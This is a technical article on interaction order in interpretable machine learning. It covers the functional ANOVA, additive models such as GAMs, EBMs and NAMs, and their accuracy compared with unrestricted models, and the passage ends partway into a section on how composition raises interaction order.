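# The accuracy cost of limiting neural networks to low-order interactions

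## What interaction order is and how a model can be limited to it

The interaction order of a predictive model is the largest number of inputs that any single part of its output depends on jointly. A model that estimates house prices by adding separate amounts for floor area, age and location has order one, even if each amount varies nonlinearly with its input. If the value of extra floor area depends on location, the model needs a term for area and location together, which raises its order to two. Cheon, Joo and Lee (2026), in *Gradient Boosting with Kolmogorov-Arnold Units for Interpretable Regression beyond Pairwise Interactions*, fitted such a model to 21,613 house sales around Seattle. In their model, enlarging a house from 1,500 to 4,000 square feet adds $300,000 to the predicted price in the north of the county and $268,000 further south. Most of both figures comes from an effect of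 area that is the same everywhere, and the $32,000 difference comes from the interaction between area and latitude.

Most widely used models have no limit on their order. A neural network computes weighted sums in successive layers and applies a fixed nonlinear function, the activation function, to each sum, so its output can depend on all of its inputs jointly. The output of a large collection of deep decision trees can too. Researchers can also build models that exclude high-order terms from the start. These models are attractive because people can inspect the remaining terms, plotting a one-input term as a curve and a two-input term as a heat map. They lose whatever accuracy the missing terms would have supplied, and measuring that loss gives some idea of how much joint dependence real tasks contain.

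### What counts as joint dependence

Writing two inputs inside one term proves nothing, since A + B is a term with two inputs in it and yet falls apart into two separate pieces. The functional ANOVA (analysis of variance), which the statistician Wassily Hoeffding introduced in 1948, removes the ambiguity. It writes a function f of d inputs as

f(x₁, …, x_d) = f₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ) + Σ fⱼₖₗ(xⱼ, xₖ, xₗ) + …

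with one term for every group of inputs, up to a last term that contains all d. When the inputs vary independently of one another, the terms follow from a simple recipe:

- f₀ is the average output.
- The main effect fⱼ is the average output with xⱼ held at a given value, minus f₀.
- The pair effect fⱼₖ is the average output with both xⱼ and xₖ held at given values, minus f₀ and minus the two main effects.

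Terms for larger groups are defined the same way. Each term is what its group contributes "after removing all lower-order effects" (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026, *Generalized Functional ANOVA*). When the inputs are independent, the terms are also uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of f. The interaction order of f is the size of the largest group whose term is not zero.

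Two yes-or-no inputs are enough to see this work. Let A and B each be 1 or 0 with equal chance, independently.

| A | B | A plus B | Exactly one of A and B | Both A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Variance share of main effects | | 100% | 0% | 67% |
| Variance share of pair effect | | 0% | 100% | 33% |

"A plus B" has an average of 1. The average is 1.5 when A is 1 and 0.5 when A is 0, so the main effect of A is plus or minus 0.5. The main effect of B is the same. Adding the two main effects to the average reproduces every row, so the pair effect is zero. "Exactly one of A and B", or XOR, has an average of 0.5, and the average stays at 0.5 when either input is held at 0 or 1. Neither input has a main effect, so a model of order one can do no better than predict 0.5 every time.

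"Both A and B" lies between a purely additive target and XOR. Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, point out that AND and OR are each XOR with main effects added and differ only in the sign of the XOR part, although they look like two different kinds of interaction. Two thirds of the variance of AND comes from its main effects. A model of order one can therefore capture most of the variance of a target of order two.

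XOR generalises to any number of inputs as the parity function, which depends only on whether the number of yeses in a group of inputs is odd or even. When the inputs are independent and equally likely to be yes or no, the pieces of the functional ANOVA are multiples of parity functions, as Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026) note in *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models*. The parity of ten such inputs is a pure tenth-order interaction, so knowing any nine of them gives no information about the answer.

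The shares depend on the data as well as on the function. Suppose A and B are each 1 nine times in ten. A alone now helps predict XOR, because B is nearly always 1, so A = 0 usually means that exactly one of them is 1. The pair effect's share of the variance falls from 100% to about 22%. This is why Lengerich and colleagues insist that an interaction effect is meaningful only for a given distribution of inputs.

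When inputs are correlated, averaging and subtracting no longer isolates pure interactions. Statisticians instead use a weaker condition, hierarchical orthogonality, which requires each term to be uncorrelated with every function of a smaller subset of its own inputs. Exactly one decomposition satisfies this condition under mild assumptions. Terms for different groups of inputs can still be correlated with each other, so on real data the variance shares need not add up to one.

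### Order and polynomial degree

Interaction order differs from polynomial degree, which is the highest total power in a polynomial. The function x⁵ has degree five but order one, because only one input appears in it. The product x₁x₂x₃ has degree three and order three. A polynomial's order can't exceed its degree, since a product of five factors contains at most five different inputs, but a polynomial of order one can have any degree. A step function or an exponential of a single input also has order one, but no finite degree. The two notions are equivalent only when every input is 0 or 1, because then x² equals x and repeated factors drop out.

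Ferrere and colleagues' estimator for continuous inputs sets the two limits separately, allowing at most K inputs per term and at most power M for each input. With eight inputs, K = 2 and M = 5, the model has 741 coefficients and can contain terms of total degree ten. Letting more inputs act together usually enlarges a model more than allowing higher powers. Here, raising K to 3 increases the count to 7,741, while doubling M to 10 increases it only to 2,881.

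### Capping the whole function and capping a layer

An order cap is a restriction built into a model that keeps every term of the whole function at or below a given order. Boosted trees are the simplest example. A decision tree sorts cases by a series of splits, each on one input, and boosting adds up many small trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. *Inherently Interpretable Tree Ensemble Learning* (Yang, Sudjianto and colleagues, 2024) explains why limiting tree depth caps the order. A tree of depth d reaches any end point after at most d splits, so the value there depends on at most d inputs. Adding trees together doesn't create higher-order terms, so the whole ensemble also has order at most d. Depth one gives a generalized additive model (GAM), a sum of one-input curves. Depth two adds pairs, as in the GA2M and its standard implementation, the explainable boosting machine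 (EBM). The boosting library XGBoost offers finer control through interaction constraints, which *Functional Decomposition and Estimation of Irreversibility in Time Series via Machine Learning* (2024) describes as an addition to the depth limit.

Neural networks can also be limited to a maximum interaction order. A neural additive model (NAM) gives each input its own small network and adds the outputs, so its order is one no matter how deep the small networks are.

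All of these designs keep their cap because they only add their pieces together. If the output of one capped piece becomes the input of another, the cap no longer holds for the whole model. For example, a layer might form two sets of weighted sums of its inputs and multiply them element by element, with no activation function. Its output has degree two, so its order is at most two. But if the first layer produces the products ab and cd, a second layer of the same kind can multiply them into abcd. Wang, Gregory and Chrysos (2026), who build image classifiers from such layers in *Activation-Free Backbones for Image Recognition*, note that a network of depth L can represent polynomials of degree 2ᴸ, so ten layers can reach degree 1,024. Their images have 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, or 150,528 numbers. With eighteen layers, the degree limit exceeds that figure and no longer rules out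 any interaction. *Polynomial, trigonometric, and tropical activations* (2025) gives the general result that L layers with activation functions of degree d produce a polynomial of degree at most dᴸ.

*Ladder Polynomial Neural Networks* (2021) describes a network in which every layer multiplies the previous layer's output by a weighted sum of the original inputs. Each layer therefore raises the polynomial degree by one instead of doubling it, so hidden layer ℓ has degree ℓ + 1. Two such hidden layers limit the whole function to degree three.

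Ordinary activation functions remove the limit on interaction order within a single layer. The square of x₁ + x₂ + x₃ contains interactions between at most two inputs, while the exponential of the same sum also contains the three-way interaction. Cheon and colleagues use this in their method, MJBoost. Each unit sums one curve per input and passes the total through another curve, which is enough to make all of the unit's inputs interact.

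### The scale on which order is counted

Most classifiers bend a sum in just this way at their output, and they do it deliberately. A sum of terms can be any number, whereas a probability has to lie between 0 and 1. Additive models therefore set the sum equal to a transformed version of the prediction. In the notation of InterpretML's *Explainable Boosting Machine*, the documentation of the software package that contains the EBM, the model is

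g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ)

where E[y] is the expected outcome and g is the link function. For yes-or-no outcomes g is normally the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)). To make a prediction, the software adds up the terms and converts the total back into a probability.

Effects that add on the log-odds scale do not add in probability. Suppose a disease has a baseline risk of 1%, and each of two risk factors multiplies the odds by nine. The factors do not interact on the log-odds scale, since each adds the same amount whether or not the other is present. In probability, one factor raises the risk from 1% to 8.3%, and both together raise it to 45%, so the second factor adds 7 percentage points on its own but 37 when the first is present. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) shows algebraically that the interaction coefficient of a logistic model can be exactly zero when the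 interaction in probability is not. *Choosing statistical models to assess biological interaction as a departure from additivity* (2023) reports a data set in which an interaction appears in a model of raw probabilities but not in models on the log and log-odds scales.

A statement about interaction order must specify a scale. For capped classifiers, the convention is to count order on the log-odds scale, and Cheon and colleagues decompose their yes-or-no models on that scale. It matters that the modeller fixes the link in advance, because the link can change the order. With a logarithmic link, for example, a product of twenty positive factors becomes a sum of twenty one-input terms, so its order drops from twenty to one. If training could shape the link freely, it would play the same role as MJBoost's outer curve, and calling the resulting model additive would not mean much.

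### The accuracy gap

Comparisons between capped and unrestricted models often use three performance measures. For numerical targets, RMSE (root mean squared error) is the square root of the average squared error, in the target's units. Log-loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the outcome that occurred, so it penalizes confident mistakes the most. AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. Because AUC depends only on ranking, it can stay the same while a model's probabilities drift away from the true frequencies, but log-loss would get worse.

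The accuracy gap is the difference in test error between an order-capped model and an unrestricted one on the same data. It is easy to measure badly. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), who maintain the benchmark *TabArena*, found that earlier benchmarks often used different versions of a data set under one name, with different features or even different targets, which made many comparisons across papers invalid. They test most of their models, including the EBM, with one default configuration and 200 random ones. These models also get the same eightfold cross-validation for choosing among configurations, the same time limit per run and the same option to average several configurations into an ensemble. The train-test splits are repeated, more often on small data sets, where chance affects the scores more. Their results show that the validation method and the averaging noticeably affect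 how well a model scores, so if a study tunes the unrestricted model carefully but runs the capped one on default settings, the gap it measures reflects the difference in tuning as well as the limit on order.

A fair comparison of shallow and deep trees may require different settings for each. Yang and colleagues calculate that 100 trees of depth two have at most 400 leaves, against 3,200 for 100 trees of depth five, and they recommend more boosting rounds for shallow trees. If both models had the same number of trees, errors caused by the shallow model's lower capacity would be wrongly attributed to the limit on interactions.

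Changing only the cap on interaction order isolates its effect on accuracy most clearly. Cheon and colleagues did this on the seven data sets they had used to develop MJBoost. Restricting every unit to two inputs raised the test RMSE by 15.6% on average. Comparing MJBoost with an EBM isolates the effect less clearly, because the two methods also smooth their curves and treat categories differently.

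Deleting the high-order terms from a trained model usually overstates the accuracy lost by training a model without them. On data about the noise of aircraft wing sections, the full MJBoost model had a test RMSE of 1.10 decibels, and deleting its terms above pairs raised the error to 3.41. An EBM, which was trained with only main effects and pairs, reached 1.55. Low-order terms can compensate for part of what the missing terms would have contributed, particularly where inputs are correlated, but only if they are trained under the limit.

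A gap can also be zero or negative. A model with fewer terms is less able to fit noise, and Yang and colleagues report that shallow ensembles sometimes predict new cases better than deep ones. A small gap is good evidence that the cap does little harm at that amount of data, but weaker evidence that the underlying process has no high-order interactions.

### How many terms there are to check

The argument for accepting some loss of accuracy is that limiting interaction order reduces the number of possible terms. A function of p inputs has up to 2ᵖ − 1 terms besides its constant, and only p(p + 1)/2 of them are main effects or pairwise interactions.

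| Inputs | Pairs | Triples | Terms of every order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 120 | 1,023 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 161,700 | about 10³⁰ |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 166,167,000 | about 10³⁰¹ |

At one minute per plot, a reader working day and night would need most of a year to check every pair of 1,000 inputs, and about 316 years to check every triple. Someone who wants to check every term therefore needs a model that has a low order or uses few of the possible terms. In practice people tend to want both, so GA2Ms include only selected pairs. Higher orders also make computation harder. Yang and colleagues stop at trees of depth three because separating out pure interactions among four or more inputs becomes difficult and sometimes impossible.

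High-order terms also make low-order terms harder to interpret. If two inputs are part of a strong three-way interaction, their joint effect changes with the third input, and the plotted surface shows only an average over that input's values, as *Function Trees* (2024) explains. Capping the interaction order removes this problem within the model, though others remain. Being able to inspect every term is valuable, but it does not guarantee that the terms describe the world. In *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025) fitted NAMs to artificial data with correlated inputs and found that two different sets of three inputs predicted almost equally well, with test RMSEs of 0.528 and 0.539, although each set implies a different explanation of what drives the outcome.

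Researchers disagree about how much accuracy to expect a model to lose when it is limited to low-order interactions. Some, including Hu, Chen and colleagues (2022) in *Using Model-Based Trees with Boosting to Fit Low-Order Functional ANOVA Models*, hold that main effects and low-order interactions are sufficient in many areas outside large-scale pattern recognition. Others hold that hard tasks, such as recognising images or understanding text, depend on many inputs jointly, so a low limit must greatly reduce accuracy on them. A third view is that interaction order depends on how the inputs are described as much as on the task, so changing the description can turn a high-order problem into a low-order one or the reverse.

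## The view that single inputs and pairs are mostly enough

People who build additive models argue that much of the advantage of complex models comes from fitting flexible curves to single inputs and including a few pairwise interactions. Boosted trees usually beat linear regression on tabular data, but high-order interactions may not be the main reason, because boosted trees can also fit a curved effect for each input and combine inputs two at a time. If curves and pairs account for nearly all of the improvement, a model can leave out every interaction among three or more inputs and lose little accuracy.

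The argument matters most where someone has to check a model before relying on it. Caruana, Koch and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, describe the usual choice in medicine as one between boosted trees and neural networks, which are accurate but hard to understand, and logistic regression, which is easy to understand but often much less accurate. Their additive model of pneumonia patients contained a term that lowered the predicted risk of death for people with asthma. That pattern came from how the data arose, and a doctor who reads the term can question it. In 2019, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin urged practitioners more generally to use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes afterwards. Fang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines*, caution that inherently interpretable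 models can sacrifice performance, and present the explainable boosting machine (EBM) as a compromise.

### Curves first, then pairs

The experimental case begins with Lou, Caruana and Gehrke (2012), in *Intelligible Models for Classification and Regression*. They compared linear models, many kinds of GAM and random forests, which average many deep trees, on eleven real data sets. They scaled the errors so that a GAM built from splines (smooth curves made of joined polynomials) scored 1.00 on each data set. On this scale, linear models averaged 1.45, the best GAM 0.95 and random forests 0.84. Replacing straight lines with curves therefore closed about four fifths of the gap in error between linear models and random forests.

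The averages combine data sets where the best GAM matches a random forest with others where it does much worse. In predicting the strength of concrete from its age and ingredients, linear regression had an RMSE of 10.43, the best GAM 4.89 and the random forest 4.98, so curves alone matched the forest. In deciding whether a printed letter belongs to the first or second half of the alphabet, the best GAM was wrong 17.2% of the time and the forest 6.2%.

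How the curves are built also affects the apparent need for interactions. Splines tended to smooth over real thresholds, and curves made from small boosted trees predicted better on most of the data sets. But the trees had to stay very small. On a data set about the state of multi-user computers, RMSE rose from 2.68 with two-leaf trees to 7.07 with sixteen-leaf trees, because the larger trees fitted noise. With a poorly fitted GAM, errors from bad curves would have been mistaken for the effect of missing interactions. Lou and colleagues attributed the remaining gap to missing interactions and suggested closing it with a few selected pairs, since people can still look at a two-input surface.

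Lou, Caruana and colleagues (2013), in *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions*, tested that suggestion on ten data sets. Their new model, GA2M, used every pair on the six data sets with the fewest inputs and 1,000 selected pairs on the other four, which is many more than "a few". The table gives some of the results, as RMSE for the first two data sets and as the percentage of wrong answers for the others.

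| Data set | Linear or logistic | GAM | GA2M | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California house prices | 7.28 | 5.76 | 5.00 | 4.90 |
| Pole (telecommunications) | 30.41 | 21.62 | 10.59 | 11.38 |
| Letter | 27.54 | 17.84 | 8.62 | 6.16 |
| Magic | 17.11 | 14.85 | 13.88 | 12.45 |
| Physics | 30.02 | 28.83 | 28.20 | 28.48 |

With the GAM's error set to 1.00, GA2M's error averaged 0.84 on the regression tasks and 0.81 on the classification tasks, compared with 0.83 and 0.79 for random forests. On the letters data, most of the GAM's shortfall in accuracy came from its lack of pairwise interactions.

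Two details weaken this result a little. First, the random forest was the only unrestricted model in the 2013 comparison, and it is not always the best one. In the 2012 experiments, another tree method, Additive Groves, had an RMSE of 4.25 on the concrete data, well below the forest's 4.98. Second, part of the benefit of pair terms may come from extra fitting capacity. Lou and colleagues ran a control that added random pairs instead of selected ones. On Gisette, which has about 5,000 inputs and some 12 million possible pairs, selected pairs reduced the error from 3.95% to 2.91%, but a thousand random pairs, few of which can have been real interactions, reduced it to 3.53%. These differences are not large compared with the variation between test splits.

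Later comparisons by proponents of this view also support it. *InterpretML* (Nori, Jenkins and colleagues, 2019) compared its new EBM with XGBoost and other methods on five classification tasks, all at default settings. The EBM's AUC was 0.851 against XGBoost's 0.850 for predicting which customers leave a telephone company, 0.928 against 0.922 for predicting income, and 0.975 against 0.981 for detecting credit card fraud. Plain logistic regression reached 0.979 on the fraud data, so that task provides little evidence about interactions of any order. In a talk abstract, Caruana describes the approach as "often as accurate as full complexity models", which roughly fits these results. Larger benchmarks with careful tuning, covered in a later section, measure the gap better.

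There is a statistical reason to expect small gaps. High-dimensional functions are hard to estimate from limited data, so, as Lou and colleagues point out, omitting high-order terms causes some error if such terms exist but avoids the error of estimating them badly. When the target is a sum of p one-input curves of limited steepness, Fang and colleagues give a mean squared error for their variant of the EBM that shrinks in proportion to p · n^(−2/3), where n is the number of cases. Halving the error then takes about 2.8 times as much data, however many inputs there are. For an arbitrary function of ten inputs with the same limit on steepness, the best possible rate is n^(−1/6), a standard result in statistics, and halving the error takes 64 times as much data. The additive model's advantage lasts only while the missing terms are small compared with the estimation error. More data reduces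 the estimation error of an unrestricted model, but it does not remove the error an additive model makes by leaving terms out.

### How an explainable boosting machine learns

The EBM is a fast implementation of the 2013 method. It learns its curves first and its surfaces afterwards.

The software first divides the range of each numerical input into bins that hold roughly equal numbers of cases. Lou and colleagues used 256 bins so that each value fits in one byte. They found that binning rarely reduced accuracy.

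All curves start at zero. The software computes the residuals, which are the differences between the actual outcomes and the current predictions, and fits a tiny tree to them using only the first input. It multiplies the tree's output by a small number, the learning rate, and adds the result to the first input's curve. Then it recomputes the residuals and does the same for each remaining input in turn, before returning to the first. Because each step is small, the order of the inputs hardly matters, and inputs that carry similar information share an effect.

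The rotation affects the curves more than the accuracy. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2021) compared the EBM with a greedy version that always updates whichever input reduces the error most, using the COMPAS data on reoffending among defendants in Broward County, Florida. The greedy version's overall loss was only 0.5% higher. But its curves showed little or no effect of race, because the curves for other inputs correlated with race included that effect, and its loss for the 31 Asian defendants was 6.5% higher.

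A small tree's cuts depend on which cases are in the training data. To reduce this noise, the software repeats the fitting on random resamples of the data and averages the results, both within each boosting step and across whole models. For the best accuracy, Nori and colleagues recommend 100 resamples at each of the two levels and 5,000 rounds of boosting, which makes up to 50 million small trees per input. Each tree uses only one input and cuts only between bins, so together they add up to a table with one number per bin, and the interaction order stays at one.

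Pairs are considered only after the single-input curves have been fitted. The residuals then contain noise and whatever the curves could not fit. A method called FAST measures how much of the residuals a crude two-input model could explain. For each pair, it splits each input's range once, which sorts the cases into four quadrants, and predicts the average residual in each quadrant. It tries every combination of splits and records the smallest sum of squared errors. The pairs with the lowest sums rank highest.

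A toy example shows the ranking. Suppose a model of hourly bicycle rentals has three yes-or-no inputs, with one case for each combination, and its curves leave these residuals:

| Working day | Commuting hour | Warm | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | +10 |
| no | no | yes | +30 |
| no | yes | no | −10 |
| no | yes | yes | −30 |
| yes | no | no | −30 |
| yes | no | yes | −10 |
| yes | yes | no | +30 |
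| yes | yes | yes | +10 |

The residuals average zero on working days and on other days, and the same holds for the other two inputs, so no curve can improve the model further. The squared residuals add up to 4,000. FAST computes the following:

| Pair | Average with neither | Second only | First only | Both | Squared error left | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working day, commuting hour | +20 | −20 | −20 | +20 | 800 | 1 |
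| Commuting hour, warm | −10 | +10 | +10 | −10 | 3,200 | 2 |
| Working day, warm | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4,000 | 3 |

FAST makes only one cut on each input in a pair, dividing the cases into four quadrants. Lou and colleagues used eight bins for numerical inputs in this step, so each pair has 49 possible combinations of cuts. FAST computes the quadrant averages from running totals for the bins, without going back to the data. On an artificial problem with ten inputs and 10,000 cases, it ranked all the pairs in under a second. Grove, an accurate older method that retrains a model with and without each interaction, took almost a week.

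In the last stage, the software freezes the curves and fits a surface to each of the highest-ranked pairs by boosting on the residuals. Ordinary tree-fitting would work poorly here because it picks the first cut by how much that cut alone reduces the error, and in the toy example no single cut reduces it at all. Lou and colleagues therefore try every position for a cut on one input, each time together with the best cuts on the other input on either side of it.

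FAST finds strong pairs reliably and weak ones less so. The artificial problem contained eleven true pairs, and FAST ranked ten of them at the top and the eleventh below a false one. With 100 inputs and 1,000 random interactions, it needed a million cases or more to rank the pairs well. Correlated inputs can also put false pairs on the list. In one test the model was given such a pair, but the pair's weight fell quickly during boosting because the true pair explained the residuals better. FAST also scores only pairs. If the residual is the parity of three inputs, every pair scores zero, so a short list of strong pairs is no evidence that higher-order interactions are absent.

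### Neural networks with the same form

The pairwise form does not depend on trees. Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2020) introduced the NAM, a set of one-input networks trained together, in *Neural Additive Models*. They found that ordinary networks learn curves too smooth to follow sudden jumps, so they designed a unit that computes f(eʷ · (x − b)), where x is the input, w and b are learned numbers and f is an activation function. A modest increase in w makes the slope very steep, since e⁴ is about 55. The practical benefit is doubtful. In their test on intensive-care patients, networks with and without the new units had similar AUCs, and Zhang and colleagues report that later work found standard units better.

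The NAM's results are similar to those of other GAMs. On California house prices, the RMSE was 0.728 for linear regression, 0.562 for the NAM, 0.557 for an EBM without pairs and 0.492 for an unrestricted neural network. The NAM's single-input curves therefore achieved about 70% of the unrestricted network's improvement over linear regression. On the intensive-care data, the AUC was 0.830 for the NAM, 0.832 for the unrestricted network and 0.844 for XGBoost. Neural basis models, a later design, are smaller than NAMs because their inputs share a set of basic curves.

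A NAM has no pair terms. *GAMI-Net* (Yang, Zhang and Sudjianto, 2020) adds them, with one small network for each main effect and one for each chosen pair. Like the EBM, it fits the main effects first, then fits the pairs to the residuals.

Chang, Caruana and Goldenberg (2021), in *NODE-GAM*, started from NODE, a network made of layers of trees in which each tree receives the original inputs and the outputs of earlier trees. Chaining trees in this way normally breaks a cap on interaction order, so they made three changes to restore it. Each tree begins with a weighted mixture of inputs, and training gradually sharpens the weights until only one input remains. The tree then uses that input at every level. Finally, a gate multiplies each connection between two trees by a number that ends up as one if they use the same input and zero if they do not. A tree for temperature can therefore build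 on earlier temperature trees, but not on a tree for the hour.

For pairs, each tree selects two inputs, and the gate connects only trees that use the same two. The model learns these selections during training, so it needs no separate ranking step like FAST.

On their data for hourly bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., four different GAMs all had an RMSE of about 100 rentals. Adding a few pairs reduced the error to 49.8, close to XGBoost's 49.2. The strongest pair was the hour and whether it was a working day. Rentals peak around 9 a.m. and 5 p.m. on working days and between 10 a.m. and 3 p.m. on other days, but a GAM has to average these two patterns into one curve. The missing pairs also seem to have distorted other curves, since the models without pairs showed rentals rising as the weather got colder, and the model with pairs did not.

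But the unrestricted NODE reached 36.2 on the same data, so pairs were not enough to match it even there. The gap was also clear on some of the six larger data sets, each with more than 500,000 cases. On Higgs, a particle physics task, the error rate was 29.7% with curves, 25.7% with pairs and 21.0% for NODE. Chang and colleagues suggest that Higgs, and a task of predicting a song's year of release, may contain important higher-order interactions. This fits the statistical argument, because with so many cases an unrestricted model can estimate complicated terms well. But size alone does not determine which model is more accurate, since on Click, another of the six, the model with pairs had a slightly lower error than NODE (33.07% against 33.12%). A later section discusses designs that add a few selected higher-order terms for data sets like Higgs.

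### Surfaces that are too irregular to read

Even if pairs are accurate enough, people may not be able to read them. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, objects that the pair surfaces in EBMs and NODE-GAMs have irregular contours and sharp local bumps that nobody can check against what they know about the subject. There can also be many surfaces, and each can be large. The EBM software now allows five pairs per input by default, so a model with eight inputs can include all 28 possible pairs. With 256 bins per input, as in the 2013 design, each surface has 65,536 cells.

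Koike restricts the shape of each surface as well as its order. A bivariate additive model, or BAM, is a sum of a few two-dimensional Gaussians, which are bell-shaped hills or valleys over a pair of inputs. Each Gaussian can be rotated and can flatten out faster on one side than on the other. Eight numbers describe it: a height, two coordinates for the centre, an angle and four widths. Training selects the pairs in the same way as in NODE-GAM. If it selects the same input twice, the Gaussian becomes a one-input curve. Because the result depends on the starting values, Koike trains each model ten times and keeps the one that fits the training data best.

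One BAM predicts survival on the Titanic with three bumps. The first raises the predicted chance of survival for women in first class, the second lowers it for adults in third class, and the third raises it for women travelling without a sibling or spouse. The model is appealing because a reader can compare each bump with the historical record.

For the accuracy comparison, Koike used 15 bumps, left the other models at their default settings, and averaged the results over five test splits. Lower RMSE and higher AUC are better.

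| Model | California housing (RMSE) | Bicycle rentals (RMSE) | Wine quality (RMSE) | Titanic (AUC) | Income (AUC) | Diabetes (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear or logistic | 0.728 | 141.9 | 0.755 | 0.855 | 0.907 | 0.825 |
| EBM, curves only | 0.550 | 99.8 | 0.698 | 0.857 | 0.928 | 0.829 |
| BAM, 15 bumps | 0.589 | 66.0 | 0.721 | 0.869 | 0.912 | 0.824 |
| EBM, curves and pairs | 0.462 | 49.4 | 0.667 | 0.865 | 0.929 | 0.831 |

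Koike concludes that BAM is about as accurate as standard GAMs and approaches GA2Ms on some data sets. The bicycle result supports this best: 15 simple bumps gave two thirds of the improvement that the EBM got from adding pairs. The Titanic result is also favorable, but the data set has only 712 passengers and the differences are well within the variation between splits. On the other four data sets, BAM did worse than an EBM without pairs, and on diabetes it did no better than logistic regression.

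The housing figures fit the reply least well. Removing pairs from the EBM raised its error from 0.462 to 0.550, while BAM, which has pairs but only simple shapes, had an error of 0.589. On that data set, flexible shapes mattered more for accuracy than pairs. This supports the claim that tabular data needs flexible curves, but it also means that a low-order model can still need complicated terms. Adding more bumps generally improved BAM's accuracy but produced more plots to inspect. It is plausible that people understand the simpler plots better, but Koike argues this from examples rather than from a test with readers.

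### Effects that fit in more than one term

The other objection is that the terms can be ambiguous. A function of two inputs can depend on only one of them, so a surface for A and B can also include an effect of A alone. Moving that effect from A's curve to the surface doesn't change the model's predictions. Two people could then inspect the same function and disagree about whether A matters by itself.

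Lengerich and colleagues remove this freedom with a procedure they call purification, which converts the terms of a finished model into those of the functional ANOVA. It takes each surface, computes the average along every row and column, and moves those averages into the curves of the two inputs. It then moves the average of each curve into the constant. Suppose a model of "both A and B" has stored everything in the pair term, and A and B are each 1 half the time:

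| A | B | Pair term at the start | After moving A's averages | After moving B's averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +0.25 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | +0.5 | +0.25 |

The average is 0 when A is 0 and 0.5 when A is 1, and these values move into A's curve. The remaining averages for B, −0.25 and +0.25, move into B's curve. After centring, the model has a constant of 0.25, main effects of ±0.25 for each input, and a pair term with the pattern of XOR. The model's predictions do not change.

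If some combinations of values are more common than others, moving the column averages can change the row averages again, so the procedure repeats. Lengerich and colleagues prove that it converges and that the number of passes grows only with the logarithm of the precision required. For models with larger groups of inputs, the procedure starts with the highest-order interactions and works down.

The effect on real models can be large. In boosted trees of depth two for California house prices, the original surface for latitude and longitude placed the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean. This disappeared after purification removed the separate effects of latitude and longitude from the surface. Fitting the curves before the pairs, as the EBM does, reduces the problem but does not eliminate it. In a GA2M of intensive-care deaths, purification left the curve for age almost unchanged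 but noticeably altered the curve for blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function that appears in many of the interactions.

Purification matters for the wider argument as well as for reading plots. The claim that main effects account for most of a model's predictions has no clear meaning until each effect is assigned to one term, because unpurified pair terms can include parts of the main effects. But purification also requires the distribution of the inputs, which analysts have to estimate from limited data. In a model trained to imitate the COMPAS risk score, Lengerich and colleagues found that different estimates of this distribution considerably changed the strength of the main effects, but not their signs.

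Correlated inputs leave a further ambiguity. Purification moves effects only between a term and terms for subsets of its own inputs, so it does not determine how two correlated inputs should divide an effect between their curves. This is why two GAMs of the COMPAS data could be almost equally accurate and disagree about race. In the extreme case that Zhang and colleagues discuss, two inputs are identical, and a model can use either one without losing accuracy. The data can't be used to determine which is right, so someone who knows the subject has to choose.

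## The view that hard tasks need many inputs jointly

Many deep learning theorists start from functions that single-input curves and pairwise interactions cannot capture at all. They argue that recognising an object or following an argument resembles these functions more than it resembles pricing a house. *Why and When Can Deep* (Poggio, Mhaskar and colleagues, 2016) traces the term "order" to *Perceptrons*, a 1969 book by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert. According to the book, some visual tasks need only small groups of inputs, while more complex ones need the whole visual field.

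### Functions with no low-order part

Parity is the clearest example. If we write each yes as −1 and each no as +1, the parity of k inputs is their product, x₁x₂…x_k, which is −1 when the number of yeses is odd. If the inputs are independent and each is yes half the time, every input averages zero, and so does the product of any group of different inputs.

Since such products are the pieces of the functional ANOVA for these inputs, a model of order below k can use only a constant and the products with fewer than k inputs. Multiply one of these products by the target. Repeated inputs cancel, because x² = 1, but at least one input is left over, so the result averages zero. The model's prediction g is therefore uncorrelated with the target f, and its mean squared error is

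E[(f − g)²] = E[f²] − 2E[fg] + E[g²] = 1 + E[g²]

This is smallest when g is zero everywhere, so the best model of order below k is a constant. Classifiers do no better on log-loss, which is a convex function of f × g when g is the score on the log-odds scale. Because f × g still averages zero, the average loss can't fall below 0.693, the loss from always predicting a probability of 50%.

Low-order models do better when scored by how many cases they get right. The rule "A or B", which needs only a sum and a threshold, agrees with XOR, the two-input case of parity, in three of the four cases. But Minsky and Papert proved that no threshold on a sum of terms gets parity right in every case unless some term includes all the inputs. These results concern what a low-order model can represent. A later section covers how many examples a network needs to learn parity.

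### How composition raises the order

Few practical tasks look like parity, so the wider argument is about composition. Poggio and colleagues have in mind tasks in which objects consist of parts and sentences consist of words. Their standard example combines eight inputs in a tree:

f = h₃(h₂₁(h₁₁(x₁, x₂), h₁₂(x₃, x₄)), h₂₂(h₁₃(x₅, x₆), h₁₄(x₇, x₈)))

Each of the seven functions takes only two inputs, but composing them can produce an output of order eight, just as stacking layers of capped order can produce a network that exceeds the cap.

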